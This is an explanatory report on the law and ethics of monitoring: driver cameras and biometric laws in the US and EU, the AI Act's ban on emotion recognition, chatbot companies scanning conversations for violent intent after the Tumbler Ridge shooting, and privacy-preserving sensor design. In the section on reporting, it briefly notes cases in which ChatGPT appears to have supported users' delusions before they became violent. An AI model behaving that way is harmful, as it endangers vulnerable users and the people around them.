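American unions have fewer legal rules to rely on, so the contract matters more. The Teamsters' *National Master Agreement* (2023), which covers the union's members at the delivery company UPS, bans inward-facing cameras in vehicles and bars UPS from recording sound or video in the cab. UPS must disable any driver-facing function that a camera comes with and give the union proof on request. The company may use forward-facing cameras, but not for discipline.

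The agreement does allow driver-facing sensors, which may sound an alert in the cab when a driver seems distracted. During initial training and the 30-day probation period, UPS may also use them to identify where a new driver needs coaching. It may not use them at any stage of a disciplinary process, or as the only basis for rejecting a new driver.

Under a separate rule in the contract, UPS can't discipline anyone based only on information from GPS or other systems that track employees' movements, except for dishonesty. For any other violation that could lead to dismissal, it must confirm what happened by direct observation or other evidence. A driver isn't dishonest just because they remember a stop differently from the tracking data.

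For experienced drivers, the agreement keeps the alarm but removes the manager's involvement. This may reduce safety somewhat, since fatigue events in the Australian fleet fell most when managers also got involved. UPS drivers may also lose a defence, because footage of the cab sometimes clears a driver after a crash. The union decided for all the drivers, including any who would have liked a camera.

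The contract may not always be enforced. In a summary for members, the Teamsters (2023) promised that nobody would record the sensor data or pass it to management, which seems to conflict with the coaching exception for new drivers. According to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, members in some areas say managers have called drivers into the office over sensor readings. The group, which campaigns for reform within the union, calls this a clear violation and advises drivers to file a grievance under the contract, which non-union drivers don't have.

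DHL, like UPS, has accepted such limits. Teamsters for a Democratic Union reports that a tentative agreement for 3,500 DHL workers, covering 2022 to 2026, allowed outward-facing cameras but required the company to disable any driver-facing camera and audio recording.

### Signing a release in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get a person's signed written release before collecting their fingerprint, voiceprint or a scan of their hand or face geometry. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. People can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one.

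The Illinois law accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can tell drivers to sign or leave. In the EU, that kind of pressure makes consent invalid. Motherboard reported in 2021 that delivery drivers for Amazon's contractors across the United States had to sign a biometric consent form for the new van cameras or lose their jobs.

The law has nevertheless been expensive for companies that didn't get releases. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had broken it 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints at its yards without a release. The court ordered BNSF to pay $228 million, but the case later settled for $75 million. The state legislature has since limited people to one payment when a company scans them repeatedly in the same way.

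Truck drivers have also sued camera makers they may never have dealt with directly. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois allowed a driver's claim about dashcams with facial recognition to proceed. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, another federal judge allowed a claim to proceed against Lytx, whose software analyses video of drivers for signs of distraction and other risky behaviour. Neither judge decided whether the companies had broken the law.

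The Lytx case raises the harder question of whether the Illinois law covers safety software that can detect a drooping eyelid without identifying the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the law covers only scans that can identify someone. If Illinois courts agree, camera makers will have a reason to measure eyelids and gaze without creating a template of the face. The law's list also leaves out body movement, so it probably doesn't cover a robot that tracks only a worker's wrist, even though movement can identify people.

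### Does the European ban cover intentions?

The EU AI Act treats body movement more broadly. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, but doesn't mention intentions. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

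The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban as covering intentions too. The Commission argues that the ban should be similar in scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, which use the Article 3(39) definition. The Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on privacy policy. EPIC, an American privacy group, describes the Dutch position the same way in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024).

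The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban seems to leave out intentions. Legislators included both emotions and intentions in the definition but only emotions in the ban, and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. Telling the two apart is difficult in practice, since neither the Act nor the Commission defines an intention. The think tank suggests that an intention concerns the future, while an emotion is a reaction to something in the present.

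Recital 44, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, gives some support to both sides. It mentions intentions when it describes the dangers of these systems, but calls for a ban only on detecting people's "emotional state".

Article 5(1)(f) mentions neither intentions nor biometric data. The European Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the definition in Article 3(39), so it says the ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from written text. That definition also includes intentions, so anyone who applies its biometric limit but leaves intentions out of the ban needs a reason for using only part of it. One possible reason is that courts tend to read bans with heavy fines narrowly, and leaving out intentions makes this ban narrower.

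The Commission's examples don't settle whether predicting what someone will do counts as emotion recognition. It says the term covers software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that they are "furious and about to become violent", but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that this mixes an emotion with a prediction. The think tank's example of software that watches employees' faces in meetings to predict who is about to resign would be a clearer test. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

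### A robot that predicts a reach

A factory robot might use a worker's body position to predict which bin they will reach for. It does not infer the worker's mood, so whether the factory can use it could depend on how the disagreement over intentions is resolved.

The worker's movements probably count as biometric data under the AI Act. The European Commission's interpretation of the term includes body postures and movements, even if they can't identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum questions whether data that can't identify anyone should count, because the Act's preamble says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, whose definition covers only data that can identify a person. The robot might still be covered under that stricter definition, since software has recognised people from their tracked joints.

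It is less clear that choosing a bin counts as an "intention". The Act excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, so a camera that only registers a moving hand isn't covered. The European Commission says the exclusion no longer applies when software uses the gesture to infer an emotion or intention. Software that assigns a probability to each bin seems to do that. There is a better case for excluding the controller that Parma and colleagues built, because it has no list of goals.

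If predicting the bin does count as inferring an intention from biometric data, the two readings of the ban lead to these results:

| | Ban includes intentions | Ban covers emotions only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reaches to avoid injuries | Allowed only within the safety exception | Allowed |
| Predicting reaches to work faster | Banned | Allowed |
| Inferring that the worker is frustrated | Allowed only within the medical or safety exception | Same |
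| Telling workers about the system | Required | Required |
| Rules for high-risk systems | Apply once in force, if the system is lawful | Apply once in force |

The first two rows could cause problems for robots in practice. An employer whose robot already has a separate device to stop it might struggle to use the safety exception, because predicting workers' movements would mainly save time. Other protections that don't rely on prediction would also weaken the safety argument.

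One of the European Commission's examples suggests that it may not apply the ban so strictly. The Commission says a university may use eye tracking in an online exam to detect whether a student is looking at forbidden material, because the software doesn't infer emotions. If the ban also covers intentions, someone could argue that the software infers an intention to cheat, but the Commission doesn't discuss that possibility. A factory could argue that a robot following a worker's gaze to a bin is no different from the exam software.

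### What the safety exception allows

The European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly: it covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. The employer must show an objective need for the system and check whether a less intrusive method would do the same job. There must also be limits on how long the system runs, whom it covers and how widely it is used. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion, obtained before the system goes into use, as a possible safeguard.

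An employer could measure stress or a lack of concentration in someone who operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals, if either would create a specific danger. The employer couldn't use the results to assess the person's performance. Measuring stress across an office would remain illegal, even if the stated purpose was to detect burnout.

These conditions address much of what workers fear about monitoring, but they apply only to systems that infer emotions, or possibly intentions. A posture sensor that counts how often a warehouse worker bends doesn't need the exception, so the AI Act's ban on reusing the data doesn't protect that worker, though general data protection law still does.

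A footnote in the guidelines says that employers must consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it, and that data protection law will also require consent. If this means each worker's consent, the requirement conflicts with the data protection authorities' view that employees can rarely give consent freely.

### Why fatigue is different

Drowsiness cameras don't need the exception, because the Act doesn't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions or intentions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give the example of a car that tracks posture, facial expressions, eye closure and gaze to detect when a driver is losing focus, and may then take control and stop. The draft doesn't treat this monitoring as emotion recognition.

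The exclusion depends on what the software infers, not on how much it records. A camera that tracks a bus driver's face to detect sleepiness is outside the ban. If an update made the same camera detect anger, the employer would need the safety exception. If another update made it predict the driver's next turn, its legality might depend on whether the ban covers intentions.

Attention is harder to classify than fatigue. The 2026 draft treats a driver's loss of focus as a physical state, but its examples are drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden health problems, and it doesn't mention a driver who is wide awake and thinking about something else. The European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. A system for detecting cognitive distraction, which the EU may eventually require in new cars, would fall between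 the draft's examples and the Commission's example of schools.

### Customers about to rob a shop

The ban protects employees and students, but not customers. The European Commission says a supermarket may not track whether its employees are happy. The same supermarket may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track employees.

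The Commission justifies the ban by pointing to the unequal power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. Customers can shop elsewhere, but only if they know a store uses the software. A false alarm about a robbery could also do more harm than misreading a cashier's mood, and there is little evidence that violence can be predicted.

The shopper has other protections. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools counts as high-risk, so it will have to meet requirements including accuracy and human oversight. Article 5(1)(d) bans software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A supermarket might argue that a concealed weapon is such a fact, but it would have a much weaker case for nervous pacing.

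Cameras like those New York's transit agency asked about would probably fall under Europe's high-risk rules if they used faces, voices or movement to predict aggression. The European Commission's 2026 draft includes police body cameras that use gait, posture and faces to estimate whether someone is likely to fight, and classifies this as emotion recognition because the software infers anger. Predicting a fight could also have counted as inferring an intention, but the draft doesn't rely on that.

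The definition excludes systems that measure the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any individual's emotions. It also excludes software that analyzes the content of messages, since text isn't biometric data. Typing rhythm is biometric data, so a school that infers students' anger from their keystrokes faces different rules from one that searches their essays for threats.

### When the rules apply

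*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of the AI Act in July 2026. It left the ban on inferring emotions in force and did not change the definition in Article 3(39).

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
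| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the transparency duties were not generally postponed. The duty to inform people has an exception for some systems that the law permits for detecting or preventing crime, so a shopper or passenger may not always find out that one is in use.

Systems already on the market get more time. If a manufacturer sells one unit of an emotion recognition camera before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A transit agency that bought a violence predictor in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk rules applied.

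Besides changing the dates, the amendment moved machinery, including robots, to a part of the Act's annexes where only a few articles apply to high-risk safety components. The European Union will instead write equivalent requirements into its Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The list of articles that still apply to these components doesn't include Article 5. Taken literally, the change could exempt a predictor that counts as a high-risk safety component from the ban, even if the ban covers intentions. A predictor that only makes the robot faster, and whose failure would endanger nobody, would still be subject to the ban. Manufacturers would then have a reason to describe prediction as a safety function. Legislators may not have intended this result, and it isn't clear that the exemption could apply before August 2028, when the article that classifies these components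 as high-risk takes effect.

### American law on monitoring at work

The United States has no general federal law on electronic monitoring at work. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of calls and messages, but it has exceptions for consent and ordinary business use and doesn't cover silent video. An employer can usually put a camera in a truck without asking the driver.

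Other federal laws limit particular uses:

- Under the National Labor Relations Act, employers may not spy on workers' organising, and the labour board has required companies with a union to bargain over hidden cameras.
- The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations of employees, which could matter if a company uses a fatigue camera to look for a sleep disorder.
- Federal trucking rules forbid companies from using electronic driving logs to pressure drivers into working while ill or too tired.

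Federal agencies tried to extend some of these protections but later abandoned the attempts. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed that intrusive monitoring be presumed illegal if it would discourage workers from organising. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. The federal consumer finance regulator said in 2024 that companies selling reports and scores about workers must follow credit-reporting law, which would give workers a right to dispute mistakes. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

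Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell workers about monitoring, but New York's law covers phone calls, email and internet use, so it doesn't clearly apply to a camera in a cab. Notice also doesn't give workers a right to refuse monitoring, though they can complain or resign.

Since 2023, employees of larger companies in California have been able to see the personal data their employer holds and ask for corrections. Rules that the state's privacy agency completed in 2025 require companies to assess the risks before they use software to infer workers' performance, behaviour or movements from systematic observation. From January 2027, companies must also notify workers before software makes important decisions about them, such as dismissal, without meaningful human involvement, and in some cases must let them opt out.

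Colorado comes closest to giving workers a right to refuse, but its law makes an exception for safety. Since July 2025, the state has let employers require consent to the collection of biometric identifiers only for certain purposes, such as controlling access to secure areas, recording working hours, and monitoring or improving workplace safety. A Colorado trucking company could therefore still make face recognition a condition of the job if it used the system to keep drivers safe.

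## Should chatbot companies search conversations for violent intent?

The European limits on inferring emotions and intentions apply only to biometric data, so they don't stop a chatbot company from searching what its users type. People tell chatbots about their anger, their health and their families, and software that searches for violent plans has to scan all of it.

The case for searching is that some killers describe their plans beforehand. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly half of the attackers studied had done so. That figure doesn't measure how many people describe violent plans and never act on them, which determines how many of a company's alarms are false.

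### How companies decide whom to report

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it scans users' messages and behaviour with automated tools, including classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over a long conversation, because a single message may look harmless.

When the tools flag something, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or request further review. Users can appeal a ban. In a small number of cases, staff investigate more deeply, rating the overall risk against structured criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the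 police.

Staff can act on a vague but dangerous conversation even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a date. This makes their decisions harder to predict or check. In *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, Dupré criticised OpenAI for not explaining in more detail how it assesses these cases.

OpenAI has treated threats of suicide differently from threats against others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes the company as saying that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A user who threatens someone else has the same interest in privacy, but the other person's life may be at risk.

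On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a milder response. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has been less specific about when it would contact the police. Its 2025 privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data when necessary to protect anyone's health and safety, but set no threshold such as "imminent" and did not commit the company to reporting threats. Anthropic also said it could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A false alarm triggered by a story or joke could therefore stay on record for years, even if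 nobody contacts the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for graphic descriptions of gun violence. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Several alarmed reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Dupré recounts. The leaders closed the account instead, but Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT.

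On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. At her former school, she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 11 to 13, and then herself, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), Tech Times UK's account of British Columbia's lawsuit. The Logic reports that OpenAI told the police about her conversations only after the attack.

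OpenAI has maintained that the case did not meet its threshold for referral. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and victims' families have sued OpenAI in California, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the newest suits because it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

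On 21 September the province itself sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. It wants compensation for its costs, including replacing the school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

The search worked in this case. The software raised an alarm and the reviewers took it seriously, but they and the company's leaders disagreed about whether to report it. A threat is hard to call "imminent" eight months before an attack. With a lower threshold, the company would have reported this user to the police, along with others who wrote equally graphic things and hurt nobody. Without knowing how many such users there were, outsiders can't judge whether the leaders' decision was careless or only looks careless in hindsight.

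It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a warning. OpenAI argues in its motions that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools. This argument helps OpenAI in court, but the outcome probably did depend on all of them. A warning in June 2025 would at least have given those institutions eight months to act.

### More than 200 referrals

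OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to its October post. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI didn't reveal which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a specific person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI also gave no number for closed or paused accounts.

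In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users. If that number hasn't changed, 200 referrals would be one for every four million users. For nearly all users, the loss of privacy therefore comes from the automated search and the chance that a reviewer reads their messages. Outsiders can't calculate that chance without knowing how many conversations reviewers open.

The most important missing figure is how many of OpenAI's referrals to police were right. Nobody can count prevented attacks, but OpenAI could ask police forces how many of the people they visited had a weapon or had made preparations, how many faced charges, and how many turned out to be no danger.

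OpenAI wrote that its referrals help disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the case to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

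The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The missing replies could matter a great deal, because a sentence about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot had just set up a story or asked a leading question. The warning may have prevented violence, but so far the case shows only that the authorities took it seriously.

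OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a cyberstalking case in which police arrested a man who had repeatedly described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. Repeated threats against a particular person are among the clearest cases, so this one is a poor guide to the accuracy of other referrals. Police visits that turn up nothing also rarely make the news.

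For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. It doesn't list OpenAI's referrals to the police about violence. The company has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country.

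### The comparison with therapists

American law already requires some therapists to act when a patient threatens someone. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously endangers. California later limited the duty to serious threats of violence against victims the therapist can reasonably identify. Therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Smith v. Jones* (1999) that a clear, serious and imminent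 danger can override even the confidentiality between lawyer and client.

The comparison with the psychologist works fairly well once a reviewer at OpenAI has read a credible threat. Both know something that could save a life, and the person in danger doesn't. Since the company has already intruded on the user's privacy by reading the messages, protecting that privacy is a weak reason to keep quiet.

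The comparison with therapists works less well as an argument for searching conversations. Therapists have to act on what patients tell them, but they aren't legally required to go through patients' diaries. A therapist also knows the patient, can ask what he meant, and may be able to calm him down, while a reviewer usually has only a stranger's text. And a company with hundreds of millions of users will come across a far larger number of ambiguous threats than a therapist with a few dozen patients.

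It is also unclear whether therapists' duty to warn saves lives. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients stopped confiding in therapists, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways that affect homicide, so the estimate is far from conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

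### What a wrong report can do

Violent thoughts are common among people who never attack anyone. In *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993), Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked university students whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone, and most of the men and most of the women said they had. Someone venting such a fantasy to a chatbot may use the same words as someone planning an attack.

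Fiction causes similar problems. Anthropic found that its own harm detection sometimes flagged conversations about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A human reviewer would quickly dismiss these flags, but a realistic novel about a school shooting is harder to judge, particularly if its author has asked how such attacks happen.

If the reviewer mistakes a harmless user for a dangerous one, the police may arrive expecting a killer. In 2017 an officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed man, after a hoax caller claimed that someone at the address had committed a murder. A chatbot company reports in good faith and should have better evidence than a hoax caller, but the officers still rely on what someone far away has told them. People in a mental health crisis face an additional risk. In the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United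 States, about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness.

These cases show that a police visit can end in a death, but they don't show how often a referral from a chatbot company leads to one. The risk is probably much lower where officers rarely carry guns or where a mental health worker comes with them. OpenAI could reduce the risk by telling the police plainly how uncertain its information is.

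Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. Direct evidence on chatbot users is lacking, but research on other kinds of surveillance makes the concern plausible. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped abruptly after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, even though most readers of those articles presumably had done nothing wrong.

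Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative might similarly not mention them to a chatbot. They lose more by staying silent if the chatbot would have persuaded them to call a crisis line than if it would have encouraged them. Dupré describes cases in which ChatGPT appears to have supported users' delusions before the users became violent. People who are seriously planning an attack can also stay silent, so the reporting may catch fewer of them as more users learn about it.

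### Proposed laws in Canada and existing rules in the United States

After the shooting, Canadian ministers considered making companies report threats. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, warned that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). She also said a legal minimum probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI already had, according to the radio station 620 CKRM.

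The bill that followed, C-34, takes a middle course. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The danger wouldn't have to be imminent, so the threshold seems lower than OpenAI's. Van Rootselaar's conversations might well have met it.

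A lower threshold could cover a very large number of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a hundredth as many gave reasonable grounds to suspect violence against others, that would be 12,000 people a week worldwide, compared with the roughly 15 a week OpenAI now refers. The true number may be much smaller, but the commission would need an estimate to write sensible guidelines.

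C-34 would require a large chatbot service to interrupt the conversation whenever a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Although C-34 would not require companies to search for harmful content, they could not comply without software that checks every message for such intentions. But the software could do this within the conversation, without an employee reading anything or the company keeping a record.

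The bill would also make large social media companies report to the commission how often they notified the police, which agencies they contacted and in what circumstances. OpenAI's October post included only the first of these three details. Even all three together wouldn't show how many of the warnings were right.

An article in The Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push chatbot companies towards excessive caution. Law professor Michael Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) had already argued against using online harms legislation to get more reports from private chats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* supports regulation, arguing that the alternative is to leave these decisions to American companies that no Canadian regulator can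 scrutinise.

The bill was still pending in early December 2026, according to *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets providers of communication services give the government a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act may not cover conversations with a chatbot, and it doesn't require anyone to report such a danger.

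American chatbot laws have focused on suicide. California and New York require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage violence. As introduced, it didn't require companies to report dangerous users.

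| Rule | When it applies | Is a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| California law on therapists | Serious threat of violence against an identifiable victim | Yes, in effect: warning the victim and the police meets the duty |
| OpenAI's policy | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | No, but the company has said it will report |
| Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy | Disclosure necessary to protect someone's health and safety | No |
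| Stored Communications Act | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | No |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | Guidelines would set out when companies should report |

US law on child sexual abuse material offers another model. Companies must report such material when they learn of it, but they don't have to look for it. A similar rule for threats would have applied to OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 without forcing any other company to start searching. But a company could avoid the duty by not looking. Requiring companies to search would raise a constitutional problem, because a company that searches on the government's orders may count as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches.

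### Studying conversations without reading them

A company can learn how people talk about violence without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic described one method in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. A model instructed to leave out anything that could identify a person then writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few people, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. Analysts see each group's description and size.

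To test the method, the researchers ran it on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That accuracy is enough to show which topics are common, but conversations from a few people planning attacks would probably be put in a larger group or form one below the minimum size.

Clio is more useful for finding a classifier's mistakes. This kind of analysis revealed the false alarms about Dungeons & Dragons. A company could use it to estimate how many of its violence flags come from fiction, news or games, and adjust the classifier before a reviewer opens those conversations.

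For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used automated classifiers to sort users' messages by topic, without reading the messages themselves. They checked the classifiers against human judgements on a separate set of chats that users had agreed to make public. OpenAI could test a violence classifier in the same way, although people who share their chats publicly are probably less likely to reveal a violent plan in them.

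Aggregate analysis still requires software to process private conversations, and the company still holds the originals. A company can also trace a pattern back to individual users, as Anthropic did when it shut down a network of spam accounts it had found with Clio. Unless it does so, nobody can warn a potential victim. Aggregate analysis can't replace referrals, but it could provide the missing estimate of how many people write about violence for each person OpenAI reports.

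## Can a system predict while recording less?

Engineers who build cameras, eye trackers and robots can often protect people earlier than Clio does, because they decide what a sensor captures, what the software keeps and what leaves the device. Most of these protections make predictions somewhat less accurate. Accuracy suffers least when engineers leave out data that the prediction never needed. It is hardest to hide a private fact that the prediction depends on.

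### The least an alarm can reveal

Three variables describe the problem. Y is what the safety system needs to know, such as whether a worker is about to drop a part. S is what the worker wants to keep private, such as an illness. Z is what the system passes on. The aim is to choose Z so as to

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(Y;Z) ≥ r

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are unrelated. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The number r is how much the system has to know about Y to do its job. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues named this kind of problem the privacy funnel in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014).

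Suppose a camera watches 1,000 workers, 100 of whom have an illness that causes a tremor. At a given moment, 50 of the ill workers are trembling badly enough to drop a part, and so are 90 of the others, who may be cold or tired. The system raises an alarm for exactly these 140 people and passes on nothing else. Anyone who sees an alarm can work out that the worker has a 36% chance of being ill (50 out of 140), up from 10%.

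Passing on only the alarm helps, because the full recording of the tremor might reveal much more. But even a perfect alarm, which provides 0.58 bits of information about coming errors, also reveals 0.06 of the 0.47 bits needed to determine who is ill. However the recording is processed, any output that identifies every coming error must reveal at least that much about who is ill, because anyone who has it can reconstruct the alarm.

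To hide the illness completely, the system would have to flag ill workers and other workers at the same rate. It could do this by not flagging 40 of the 50 ill workers who are about to drop something, or by adding 360 false alarms for workers who are not ill, but either method would require it to identify the ill workers first.

*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) gives the general condition under which a system can produce useful output without revealing anything about a secret. A system that starts from a single yes-or-no fact can't meet the condition if that fact is correlated with the secret, but the condition is easier to meet with richer data. *Robust Privatization with Multiple Tasks and the Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff* (2020) covers the case in which the data completely determine the secret. If a recording contains 10 bits of information and the secret accounts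 for one of them, the system can release up to 9 bits without any leak. Beyond that, the leak grows in proportion to the extra information released.

Mutual information is an average, and *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) argues that it ignores an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. But counting correct guesses can also miss a leak. In the tremor example, "not ill" is the best guess about every worker, with or without an alarm, so the guesser is right 90% of the time in both cases. A manager who became suspicious of flagged workers would still be acting on the leaked information.

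### Processing on the device

A car can analyse each camera frame on its own computer, keep the result and delete the image at once. Deleting the image doesn't make the prediction less accurate, because the software has already analysed it. The computer has to be fast enough, but *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) describes a system that runs on cheap equipment. The paper also recommends passing on summaries that cover a period of time instead of a label for every frame.

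If the system deletes its video, a driver who gets a warning for checking a mirror has no footage to prove that's what happened, and the carmaker has no examples of missed cases to improve the software with.

The data left after deletion can still identify people. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested this at each stage of an eye-tracking system, using recordings of 36 people. Their software identified the right person from the original images of the eye 97.7% of the time. After a neural network reduced each image to 192 numbers, accuracy was 94.3%, and a further reduction to 8 numbers only lowered it to 93.2%. With the direction of gaze alone, accuracy was 72.6%.

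Rounding the gaze direction to one of 128 cells in a grid cut identification to 38.1%, against 2.8% for random guessing, and added 0.29 degrees to an average gaze error that was already 7.1 degrees. The cells measured about 6 by 7.5 degrees, so the same rounding would reduce a precise eye tracker's accuracy much more. A distraction warning could use even coarser output, since it depends only on whether the eyes are on the lower part of the cabin.

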